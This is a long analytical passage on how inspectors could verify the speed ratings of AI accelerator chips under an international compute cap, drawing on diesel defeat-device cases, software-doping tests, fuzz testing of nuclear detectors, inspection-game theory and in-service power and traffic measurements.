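Almost as soon as the new tests began, the EPA suspected that some Fiat Chrysler vehicles had defeat devices, and it had told the company so by November 2015, according to *EPA Suspected Fiat Chrysler Was Using ‘Defeat Device’ in 2015* (Shepardson, 2017). According to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*, the agency found these devices, and those in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre cars, through the expanded programme. At its own laboratory, it identified at least eight undeclared auxiliary emission control devices in about 101,000 Jeeps and Ram pickup trucks.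 In January 2019, Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay a civil penalty of $305 million.

The EPA was describing its own success, and it was examining every diesel model closely, so the extra attention may have mattered as much as the surprise. Still, Fiat Chrysler had got these vehicles through the standard tests for three model years. The agency concluded it should constantly adjust its tests in ways manufacturers can't anticipate. Canada also made its tests less predictable after the scandal, according to an official's testimony on openparliament.ca.

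### European cars before and after road testing

European researchers had good evidence that the laboratory itself was a cue that a car was being tested. In a British government programme, testers drove diesel cars through the official cycle on an outdoor track. Nearly all the conditions a driver controls were the same as in the laboratory, where the cars met their emission limits. *Current vehicle emission standards will not mitigate climate change* reports that a large majority emitted more than twice the NOx limit on the track or in ordinary road driving.

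*Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture* makes a similar comparison using road data. The researchers recalculated each car's laboratory result from its emissions on the road under similar operating conditions. The median discrepancy was still 206% for diesels, while petrol cars showed good agreement. The researchers concluded that neither gentle driving nor the narrow temperature range in the official test could explain much of the excess, and that improper use of defeat strategies was the more likely cause.

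The European Union made a road emissions test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes in a town, on country roads and on a motorway while carrying portable instruments. The test does not set the car's speed second by second, so traffic, weather and the driver make every trip different. New diesels could at first emit up to 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The multiplier later fell to 1.43, to allow only for the portable instruments' lower accuracy.

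Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019), in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions*, measured car emissions at the European Commission's research centre in Italy. Seven diesels that had never needed to pass a road test emitted a median of 147 milligrams per kilometre on valid test trips, while three newer diesels that had passed one emitted between 57 and 119.

Three cars are a small sample, but roadside measurements of many more show a similar pattern. Farren, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *An Ambient Measurement Technique for Vehicle Emission Quantification*, sampled the exhaust of passing traffic in York, England. Euro 6 diesel cars emitted 7.83 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel if they predated the road test, and 4.01 grams if they had gone through it. Euro 6 petrol cars emitted 1.35 grams in both groups, so the road test explains the diesel improvement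 better than the cars' age does.

*Highly Disaggregated Particulate and Gaseous Vehicle Emission Factors* (Farren, Knoll and colleagues, 2025) also reports much lower NOx from road-tested diesels measured in Milan, but Ford's emitted almost three times as much as other makers'.

Manufacturers also seem to have designed for the range of driving that the test covers. When Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues had drivers accelerate harder on the same routes, within Italian traffic law, the three newer diesels emitted 188 to 338 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Hard acceleration makes diesel engines produce more NOx, so this doesn't show cheating. But one Škoda emitted only 40 milligrams when driven this way, so much lower emissions were technically possible. A random test of hardware accelerators would likewise reveal little about workloads outside the range it draws from.

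### A small change to the official cycle

The British testers kept the cycle and changed the place. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, kept the car in the laboratory and changed the cycle. They call hidden behaviour that serves the manufacturer against the user's or society's interests "software doping", and they propose a formal rule for detecting it. The rule needs four things: a standard input, a way to measure how far another input is from it, a way to measure how far apart two outputs are, and a limit for each distance. For a car, it says:

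if |altered speed − official speed| ≤ κ_in at every moment, then |altered NOx − official NOx| ≤ κ_out

A product is "robustly clean" if it obeys this rule for every permitted change. For a car, a small change in driving should cause only a small change in exhaust emissions. Real products don't give exactly the same output twice, so the full rule compares sets of possible outputs. Every output the product could give in one case needs a close match among those it could give in the other.

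The researchers tried this on a Nissan van with a Renault diesel engine. They allowed the speed to differ by up to 15 km/h and NOx by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre. One altered cycle had harder acceleration at four points. The other raised and lowered the official speed by up to 5 km/h in a gentle wave that repeated about every 13 seconds.

| Cycle | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from official cycle | Result |
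|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 180 | – | – |
| Harder acceleration | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| Added wave | 584 | 404 | Fail |

The wave raised NOx to 3.24 times the official figure. The van's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 4%, so it wasn't burning more fuel. Repeatedly speeding up and slowing down could still account for some of the rise, and the researchers report only one drive of each kind, in one van. Their result on the official cycle also didn't match the van's data sheet, probably because they hadn't calibrated the set-up as the manufacturer would. But the van failed by a large margin, even against the generous limits they had chosen.

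An accelerator inspector could replace speed with matrix size and NOx with the share of peak throughput. The limits would have to be set more carefully, because chips can have sudden drops in performance even when no one has manipulated the test. The H100's multiplying units sit in 132 groups. If simple software splits a multiplication into 132 equal pieces, all the groups finish together. With 133 pieces, one group has to run a second round while the other 131 wait, which cuts throughput by about half. An inspector who didn't know this could mistake a scheduling problem for a defeat device.

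Biewer and colleagues point out that passing a test doesn't prove that a product is clean. A tester sees one run at a time and can't observe everything the product might have done. A product could also change its behaviour gradually, so that each small step passes even though the total change is large.

### Secret random inputs for arms-control instruments

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their own equipment. They may need to measure a warhead's radiation to check that it is genuine, but the host will insist on examining the detector first, in case it is unsafe or records secrets. This gives the host a chance to tamper with the detector. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to send such equipment 30 days ahead.

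Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, adapted a method that programmers use to find bugs by feeding software random inputs. It works as follows:

1. The inspector runs the detector through a long series of random settings, records the results as a baseline and keeps the settings secret.
2. The host examines the detector and may tamper with it.
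3. The two sides measure the warhead together.
4. The inspector takes the detector back, repeats the same settings in the same order and compares the results with the baseline.

Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same result twice. The detector sorts gamma rays into 1,024 channels by energy and counts the rays in each. For every pair of runs, the researchers calculated a modified version of the reduced chi-squared statistic:

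χ²/ν = average over all channels of (first count − second count)² ÷ (first count + second count)

The denominator is roughly the squared difference that chance alone would produce, so the average should be about 1 if nothing has changed. A channel with 400 counts in the first run and 420 in the second contributes 0.5 (20² ÷ 820). With 480 in the second run, it would contribute 7.3 (80² ÷ 880).

The researchers then attacked their own detector in two ways. In one attack, hidden code duplicated about 10% of the detected gamma rays, but only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the host knew the inspection would take place. A host could use this to hide that it had removed a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, which ranged from 1 to 4 p.m., so about a third of the runs triggered the code. Of 100 runs, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of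 2, compared with none before the tampering.

The other attack monitored the total count and added or deleted detections to bring it closer to an expected figure. Random changes to the detector's settings shifted the true total, which made these adjustments detectable. With this attack, 70 of 100 runs exceeded the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold at 4 to allow for drift in the detector's sensitivity between sessions, but one run without the attack still caused a false alarm.

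These attacks were simple, and the people who designed them also designed the test. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that hidden code could stay inactive until it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Their tests used radioactive caesium, which would never have triggered such code, so an inspector might need real uranium and plutonium samples. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 comparisons would have a 63% chance of at least one. An inspector also can't spend weeks trying millions of settings.

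### What to compare a foreign chip with

A nuclear inspector has the great advantage of owning the detector and measuring it before the host touches it. An accelerator under a cap belongs to the host from the start. If the host also designed it, an outsider may never be able to confirm that the chip hasn't been rigged.

If the chip is on general sale, the inspector can buy another one and run the same random sequence on both. A single chip's speed normally varies by 1% to 6.5% between runs, so a consistent gap of 20% would be hard to explain by chance. The inspector must also check that the two chips are physically the same, because Nvidia has sold different cards under the name RTX 3060.

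A state that does not otherwise share its chips could give inspectors samples. The inspectors would pick a few chips from each production batch, measure their speed and keep them under seal. If the host later installed firmware that slowed its other chips during tests, the samples would still run at their original speed. Vavrek and colleagues suggest making several copies of a detector, so that each side can choose at random which one to use and take others apart. Inspectors could do the same with sample chips. But if the manufacturer built the slowdown into every chip, the samples would be slow too, and comparing them with the other chips would not reveal it.

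The ceiling calculated from the chip's design is another possible baseline, though a much less precise one. An inspector could also follow Biewer and colleagues and compare the chip's results on a public test with its results on slightly altered versions of that test. This requires no second chip, but it can reveal only inconsistent behaviour.

Sealed samples and a calculated ceiling would probably be the best combination for a foreign chip. The samples would guard against later tampering, and the ceiling would give some protection against a factory that cheated from the beginning. Neither is as good as a baseline from a device the inspector has always controlled.

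### Keeping random tests comparable

A fixed test gives every state the same task but is easy to recognise. If two states get different random tasks, their ratings will depend partly on luck, and the state that does worse can reasonably complain.

The European road test limits how much a trip can vary. Roughly a third of the distance must be in town, a third on country roads and a third on motorways. The temperature must normally be between 0 and 30 °C and the altitude no more than 700 metres. Testers may go somewhat beyond these temperature and altitude limits, but they then divide the measured emissions by 1.6 to allow for the harder conditions.

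An agreement on computing power could make such an allowance for every task. Negotiators would agree on a large family of workloads and measure beforehand how fast a reference chip runs each kind. The rating would then be:

rating = average of (tested chip's speed ÷ reference chip's speed) over the tasks drawn

Suppose one draw contains two tasks that the reference chip runs at 700 and 500 trillion operations per second, and another contains two that it runs at 600 and 350. A chip that is 90% as fast on every task would reach 630 and 450 in the first draw and 540 and 315 in the second, so its rating would be 0.9 both times.

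Real chips aren't so consistent. A chip with fast memory, for example, will do relatively well on some tasks and worse on others. But drawing more tasks reduces the effect of luck. If the ratios typically varied by 10% around a chip's true average, the average over 25 tasks would typically be off by about 2% (10 ÷ √25), and at ten minutes per task the test would take a little over four hours. Luck is therefore a fairly small problem. Agreeing on what belongs in the family would be harder, since each state would want to include the kinds of work that its own chips do badly.

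Both sides would also need to trust the draw. Each could write down a secret random number and give the other a sealed copy. They would then open both copies and use the sum of the numbers to select the tasks. Neither side could steer the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

The EPA's arrangement is simpler. It kept the standard cycles for certifying cars and added secret tests to look for cheating. An accelerator agreement could use a fixed public test to set the rating and random tests to check it. If a chip did much better on the random tasks than its public result predicted, the inspector would raise the rating. Small differences due to luck would not affect it. This arrangement seems better for a first agreement because negotiators would need only rough estimates of each task's difficulty.

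### Chips that randomisation cannot expose

None of this helps if the chip is slow on everything during the test, for example because the host has lowered its clock speed. The chip would still satisfy Biewer and colleagues' rule, because it would respond consistently to small changes. Vavrek and colleagues' method would expose this only if the inspector had a baseline from before the slowdown began.

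The chip's firmware could also detect a test from cues outside the workload, such as a newly installed driver, a disconnected network or the date of the inspection. Changing the matrices removes none of these cues. The inspector can vary some of them, as Vavrek and colleagues did with the clock, but only those the inspector has thought of.

A chip that runs fast only on work it recognises as its owner's is harder still to expose. If it ran at full speed on one in every thousand tasks in the agreed family, an inspector who drew 100 tasks at random would have about a 10% chance of hitting a fast one, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A careful owner could make detection far less likely by attaching a secret 128-bit code to its own jobs and having the firmware slow down everything else. A random test would then have effectively no chance (one in 2¹²⁸) of matching the code.

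Using real samples of the host's work, like the uranium and plutonium samples for the detector, would only partly solve this. The inspector could ask for a copy of a real training job, but the host could leave out the code, and the job would run as slowly as any other test. The inspector would have to measure the job while the host was running it for its own purposes and needed the chips at full speed.

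## Unannounced tests and measurement of chips in service

A random workload hides the content of a rating test, but the host may still know when and where the test will happen and which chips it will use. An unannounced test withholds some or all of this information. It works well against slow preparations, such as moving hardware between buildings, but badly against a power limit that an administrator can change in seconds. Measuring chips in service, while they do the host's own work, is harder to cheat because the host wants that work to run fast. However, most of the equipment for it is experimental or doesn't exist yet.

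### What each kind of surprise adds

If the host doesn't know when a test will happen, it can't install slower software the evening before. It has to slow its chips after the inspector gives notice, or leave them slow permanently and lose the computing power it was cheating to get. The length of the notice limits what the host can change. Replacing chips throughout a building could take days and restarting them with different software perhaps minutes, but changing a power limit takes seconds. No inspector can get from the gate to the racks that fast, so unannounced tests also require instruments that are already in the building and recording.

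If the host doesn't know which site inspectors will visit, it can't prepare one model site and neglect the rest. Suppose 2 of its 20 sites contain chips that are faster than declared. An inspector who picks five sites at random has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Visiting several sites at once also stops the host from moving chips between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses simultaneous inspections against "borrowing", where two plants show inspectors the same material. A host under a cap would instead move its fastest chips out of a building before the inspectors arrived.

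If the host doesn't know which chips the inspector will test, it can't offer its slowest ones. The American rule of January 2026 already lets the laboratory choose the sample. If the inspector chooses chips at random, they can also calculate how many to test.

### How many chips to test

Suppose the host has altered a share p of its chips so that they run faster in service than their rating. One randomly chosen chip is unaltered with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n chips are all unaltered is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the inspector needs:

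(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An inspector who wants a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip in a random sample needs to test 59 chips if 5% are altered and 299 if 1% are. In the first case, a sample of 58 would leave a 5.1% chance of missing every altered chip (0.95⁵⁸), and a sample of 59 lowers that to 4.8%. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, so 95% is a demanding standard.

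| Share of chips altered | Chips to test for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet unless the fleet is small. For small groups the IAEA uses n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to check, N the total number of items, D the number of falsified ones and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. With 200 chips, 10 of them altered, and β = 0.05, this gives a sample of 52 instead of 59.

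The agency chooses D by asking how many false items a state would need to divert a significant amount of material. By the same reasoning, sampling looks very effective under a cap. If 1% of a host's chips secretly run a third faster than their rating, the host's total capacity is only 0.3% too high. To exceed the cap by 10%, the host would have to alter 30% of its chips, and nine random tests would then have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

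All this assumes that the test exposes every altered chip the inspector picks. If it exposes only half of them, finding one in a fleet with 5% altered takes 119 tests. If the host has installed firmware that slows every chip alike during rating tests, testing more than one chip doesn't help, because each gives the same slow result and the fleet contains no normal chip to compare it with.

Sampling also fails if the host can switch the alteration off. A chip that runs above its rating in the morning but returns to its rating before an afternoon test will pass. Random sampling is therefore good at finding a minority of chips with a permanent difference, such as extra working units. A competent host would instead alter every chip in the same way or use a change it can reverse.

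### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists call the contest between an inspector and a party with a reason to cheat an inspection game. In the version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspector who visits catches a violator with some probability λ. A violator who is caught pays a fine, and one who escapes keeps the profit. Let i be the chance of a visit, G the gain from cheating and F the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if:

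i × λ × F > (1 − i × λ) × G

which is the same as i × λ > G ÷ (G + F).

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. To reach that with a test that catches half of all cheats, the inspector has to visit with a probability of 40%. If the penalty only equals the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, so a test that catches 40% of cheats can't deter anyone even if the inspector comes every time. For firmware that no test can detect, λ is zero and more visits don't help.

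The penalty for a state is hard to estimate. It could include lost trade, or rivals leaving the agreement and building more chips. It could also be close to nothing, as it was for Italy when Britain learned the Gorizia's true weight and did not pursue the matter.

When inspectors can choose how often to visit, each side's equilibrium behaviour in the inspection game depends entirely on the other side's payoffs, according to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025). A heavier penalty for cheating therefore leads inspectors to visit less often, while the rate of cheating depends on what inspections cost and what inspectors gain by catching someone.

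*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of visits, which the other party can count. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other party behaves legally as long as visits remain. An agreement should therefore specify the inspection rate and require the dates to be drawn at random. It should not set a fixed annual quota, because a host that has had its last visit of the year could break the rules until January without risking another. If each week has a one-in-four chance of a visit, the host gets about 13 visits a year on average and never knows whether a visit is the last.

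### Short notice and the mailbox

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. Its standard agreement also lets it carry out some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without notice. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That averages two or three per location, so the agency can't rely on frequent visits.

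Short-notice random inspections reveal more per visit when the operator has to declare its figures beforehand. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, explain how this works at plants that make nuclear fuel. Every day the operator enters what the plant has received, produced and shipped into a "mailbox", a secure, tamper-resistant computer, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date, open the mailbox and check that day's entries against the material on site. The operator can't correct a false entry once they arrive.

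Boyer and colleagues, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wanted to extend the method to plants that enrich uranium. Their example is unusually close to a false chip rating, because the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20%. Using the hidden capacity, the plant needs about 19 days to make enough undeclared enriched uranium to matter. The operator has 351 days a year on which to do this, after leaving out a two-week inspection whose date everyone knows. With r random visits, the chance of catching the plant in the act is:

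1 − (1 − 19 ÷ 351)ʳ

Thirteen visits give a chance of just over 50%, but a 95% chance would take 54 visits. A long training run would be easier to catch. If a host used hidden speed for 90 days of the year, 11 random visits would give a 95% chance that at least one fell within that period.

The comparison with centrifuge plants fails because a host could lower a chip's power limit before inspectors got past the entrance. Centrifuge plant operators agreed to let inspectors into the most sensitive halls within two hours, and would struggle to disconnect and hide heavy cylinders of uranium in that time. Boyer and colleagues also proposed cameras that inspectors could switch on when they announced the visit, to record any attempt.

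A power meter could serve the same purpose as the cameras. If a building's power draw fell by a third one minute after the inspector announced a visit, the host would have to explain the drop. The mailbox would also work well for chips. Each hour, the host could deposit a list of its jobs, the chips running them, their software versions and their speeds. It would have to commit to these entries before knowing whether anyone would check them.

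### What roadside measurement has found

Roadside emissions measurement goes further than a surprise test because it measures cars in ordinary use. An instrument beside the road samples the exhaust of passing cars. A single sample is weak evidence about a car, which may have been accelerating at that moment, so researchers compare averages for large groups.

Farren and colleagues used roadside measurements to find the improvement in road-tested diesels in York and the unusually high NOx emissions from Ford's in Milan. The road-tested diesels in Milan had all passed the same official test, so nobody could have identified Ford's as unusual from that result. The roadside data didn't explain the difference, but a regulator could use them to choose which cars to test in a laboratory.

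Accelerators do not run in public view, as cars do on the road. The nearest equivalents to on-road tests are measurements of the electricity and data going in and out of a building, and reports from customers who rent the chips. An inspector could likewise use these to find fleets that deserve a closer look.

### Electricity

A power meter outside the chips is useful because the host's software can't alter its readings. But comparing a chip's power draw in the rating test with its draw in service is not a reliable check, because the host can run wasteful software during the test that uses full power and does less work.

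Converting watts into an amount of computing is much harder. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even if the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some data takes more energy to process.

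A host can exploit that range because the inspector has to accept a reading that fits the high end, 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the host runs its declared work at the low end, it has 1.09 picojoules left over for every declared operation. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the host can fit in about two hidden operations for each declared one, as long as the chip has time for them.

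Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, given that time limit, a meter could in the worst case fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared-format capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit work runs faster. This bound is pessimistic, since perhaps no real schedule can achieve all the favourable conditions at once. But they also built a schedule that hid 41% while using the same energy as an honest run.

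The bound falls to 34% if the inspector can rerun the declared work, measure the resources it uses, and knows the clock speed at which the host ran it. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at around 100%. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, because circuits emit radio waves at the frequency at which they switch. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough for an inspection. The method would be especially worth developing for ratings, because lowering the clock speed is one of the easiest ways to make a chip look slow.

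Detailed electrical recordings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe clamped to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 to record its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current pattern of the declared work (running a trained language model or sitting idle) and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

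The weak point was the reference recording, about 28 minutes of declared work that the program needed to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the program missed the best-hidden training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A host that controlled the chip during the recording could do this on purpose. References also have to cover several days, because with a short reference from a single day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

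This experiment used one chip and a tiny model, and was meant to identify what the chip was doing, not to measure its speed. It suggests a way to check a rating, though Kimpson didn't test it. Training repeats the same steps, which produces a repeating pattern in the current. An inspector who knew how many operations each step took could calculate the chip's speed by counting the steps in a given time, without relying on the host's software.

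### Network traffic and on-chip counters

Traffic records give another lower limit on a chip's speed. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to process one token. If the records show 2,500 tokens per second for every chip running the model, each chip is doing at least 350 trillion operations per second, so a rating of 300 trillion must be too low.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would intercept every link between a data centre and the outside world and store a hash of the traffic, a short code calculated from the data. An inspector could later pick any record and demand the original data, and the host couldn't substitute different data without changing the hash. This external traffic would reveal much less about training, where most of the data moves between chips inside the data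 centre. Baker and colleagues suggest tapping those internal connections too, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

The chips already record much of what an inspector wants to know. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress these counters.

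Monfared and colleagues propose bypassing the counters. The inspector sends the chip a random calculation at a random moment, such as multiplying two matrices whose product nobody could have computed in advance, then checks the answer and times the reply. A fast, correct reply shows that the hardware was available and at least that fast. A slow reply might mean that the chip was busy with other work, but a host that wants a low rating also has a reason to reply slowly. These challenges are therefore more useful for checking that a supposedly idle chip is idle than for setting an upper bound on its speed.

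### The host's own jobs

The most promising check uses work that the host needs to finish quickly. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An inspector could use the same records to check ratings.

Suppose the host declares a training job of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips, each rated at 300 trillion operations per second. At that rate the job takes 3.9 days. If it took 2.9 days according to the host's records, the chips averaged 400 trillion operations per second and the rating is too low. The host could enter a false time of 3.9 days, but then it has to account for what the chips did during the extra day. If they sat idle, that should be visible in the power record, and if they did other work, that work is missing from the register.

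The host might instead understate the number of operations. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors rerun random parts of declared jobs on separate chips, which would confirm that the jobs were real and show how much work they took. They also list declared jobs that look unnecessarily slow as a warning sign of hidden computing. To recognize a slow job, an inspector must know how fast it should run on that hardware, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this speed as an unsolved problem. For a chip that only the host owns, the inspector has only the calculated ceiling to use.

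A rerun may not match the original result exactly, even if the host is honest, because accelerators round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. A cheating host could blame any difference on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this problem for trained models, so that an inspector could choose past computations to rerun and require identical results.

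| Measurement | What it could show about a rating | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a building | Sudden slowdowns, and a very rough limit on work done | In use for billing |
| Current probe on a chip | A change in the kind of work, possibly the pace of training | Tested on one H200 |
| Existing on-chip counters | Operations and memory traffic | In use, but the host can alter them |
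| Tamper-resistant counters | The same, with less trust in the host | Needs research |
| Recorder on outside links | Tokens processed per second | Proposed |
| Reruns on trusted chips | How much work a declared job took | Methods in development, trusted sites not built |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering built into the chip, and another four years to get it into enough machines. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, while most technical methods need years of work. Inspections are also more common in treaty proposals. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which another party can demand when it is suspicious. Only three include rerunning declared jobs.

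### Secret work and idle chips

Governments will object that inspectors could learn military secrets or steal valuable models. Nuclear inspectors face similar objections, and the IAEA can agree to "managed access", which lets a state protect sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do their job. For reruns, Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides guard. The inspector would supply the chips, and the host would control everything that left the building, so that only an agreed amount of information could get out.

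This arrangement might satisfy an AI company, but it is hard to imagine a defence ministry handing over a model for planning military operations. Unannounced tests also conflict with secrecy, because a host given time to cover up secret equipment would have more than enough time to change a chip's settings. A reasonable compromise would let the host exempt some buildings from detailed measurement, but every chip in them would count at its calculated ceiling. Those chips would then use up more of the host's allowance, which would give it a reason to keep the exempt area small.

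Another objection is that chips in service often look slow for innocent reasons, such as a lack of customers. A fleet's average speed over a month depends more on how busy its owner was than on what the chips can do. A host could also deliberately lower measured speeds by giving the chips memory-heavy work. Like a rating test, measurement in service can therefore prove that a rating is too low but not that it is high enough. The inspector should use the fastest sustained period in the records and ignore the average.

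### Rating a chip by its highest observed speed

An agreement could set a chip's rating at the highest speed that anyone has observed in a test or in service. The rating could then rise but never fall. A host would gain nothing by slowing its chips during a test if inspectors later measured them running faster.

The rule would need some protection against flukes, because a chip can briefly exceed its long-term power limit and the highest of a thousand readings is usually partly due to luck. Requiring the chip to sustain the speed for an hour or more, over several runs, would rule out most flukes.

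Measuring chips in service would also solve the problem of software updates, but it would burden honest states. A state with 75,000 chips rated at 400 trillion operations per second would be exactly at a cap of 30 exaFLOP/s. If a new software release made the chips 10% faster, the state would have 33 exaFLOP/s and would have to switch off about 6,800 chips, although it had bought no new ones. Updating ratings on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, would at least let the state plan. Between those dates, the host could register each important software version before using it, and inspectors could check that the chips were running a registered version.

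The rule's main weakness is that it rewards a host for keeping observed speeds low. An honest state's engineers could spend months making training faster, and the state would then lose chips in proportion. It would save electricity but gain no computing power. A less honest state would use its best software only where nobody was measuring. If inspectors could measure all of a host's work, the host would have to leave that software unused to keep it hidden, which for the inspectors is nearly as good as the host not having it. If they could measure only some of the work, the host would move its most important jobs to the unmeasured chips.

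Even full coverage would not stop a state from keeping faster software in reserve. It could comply for years, then install the software on the day it left the agreement and have a third more computing power than its rivals had planned for.

Pooling observations would help with chips that many parties own. If a company in one country got 440 trillion operations per second out of a chip, that figure would become the rating for every state that owned the same model, so no host could keep the rating down by running its own chips slowly. There would be no outside record for chips that a state builds only for itself. To remove the incentive to hide the speed of those chips, an agreement would have to start from the calculated ceiling, even though it overstates what the chips deliver.
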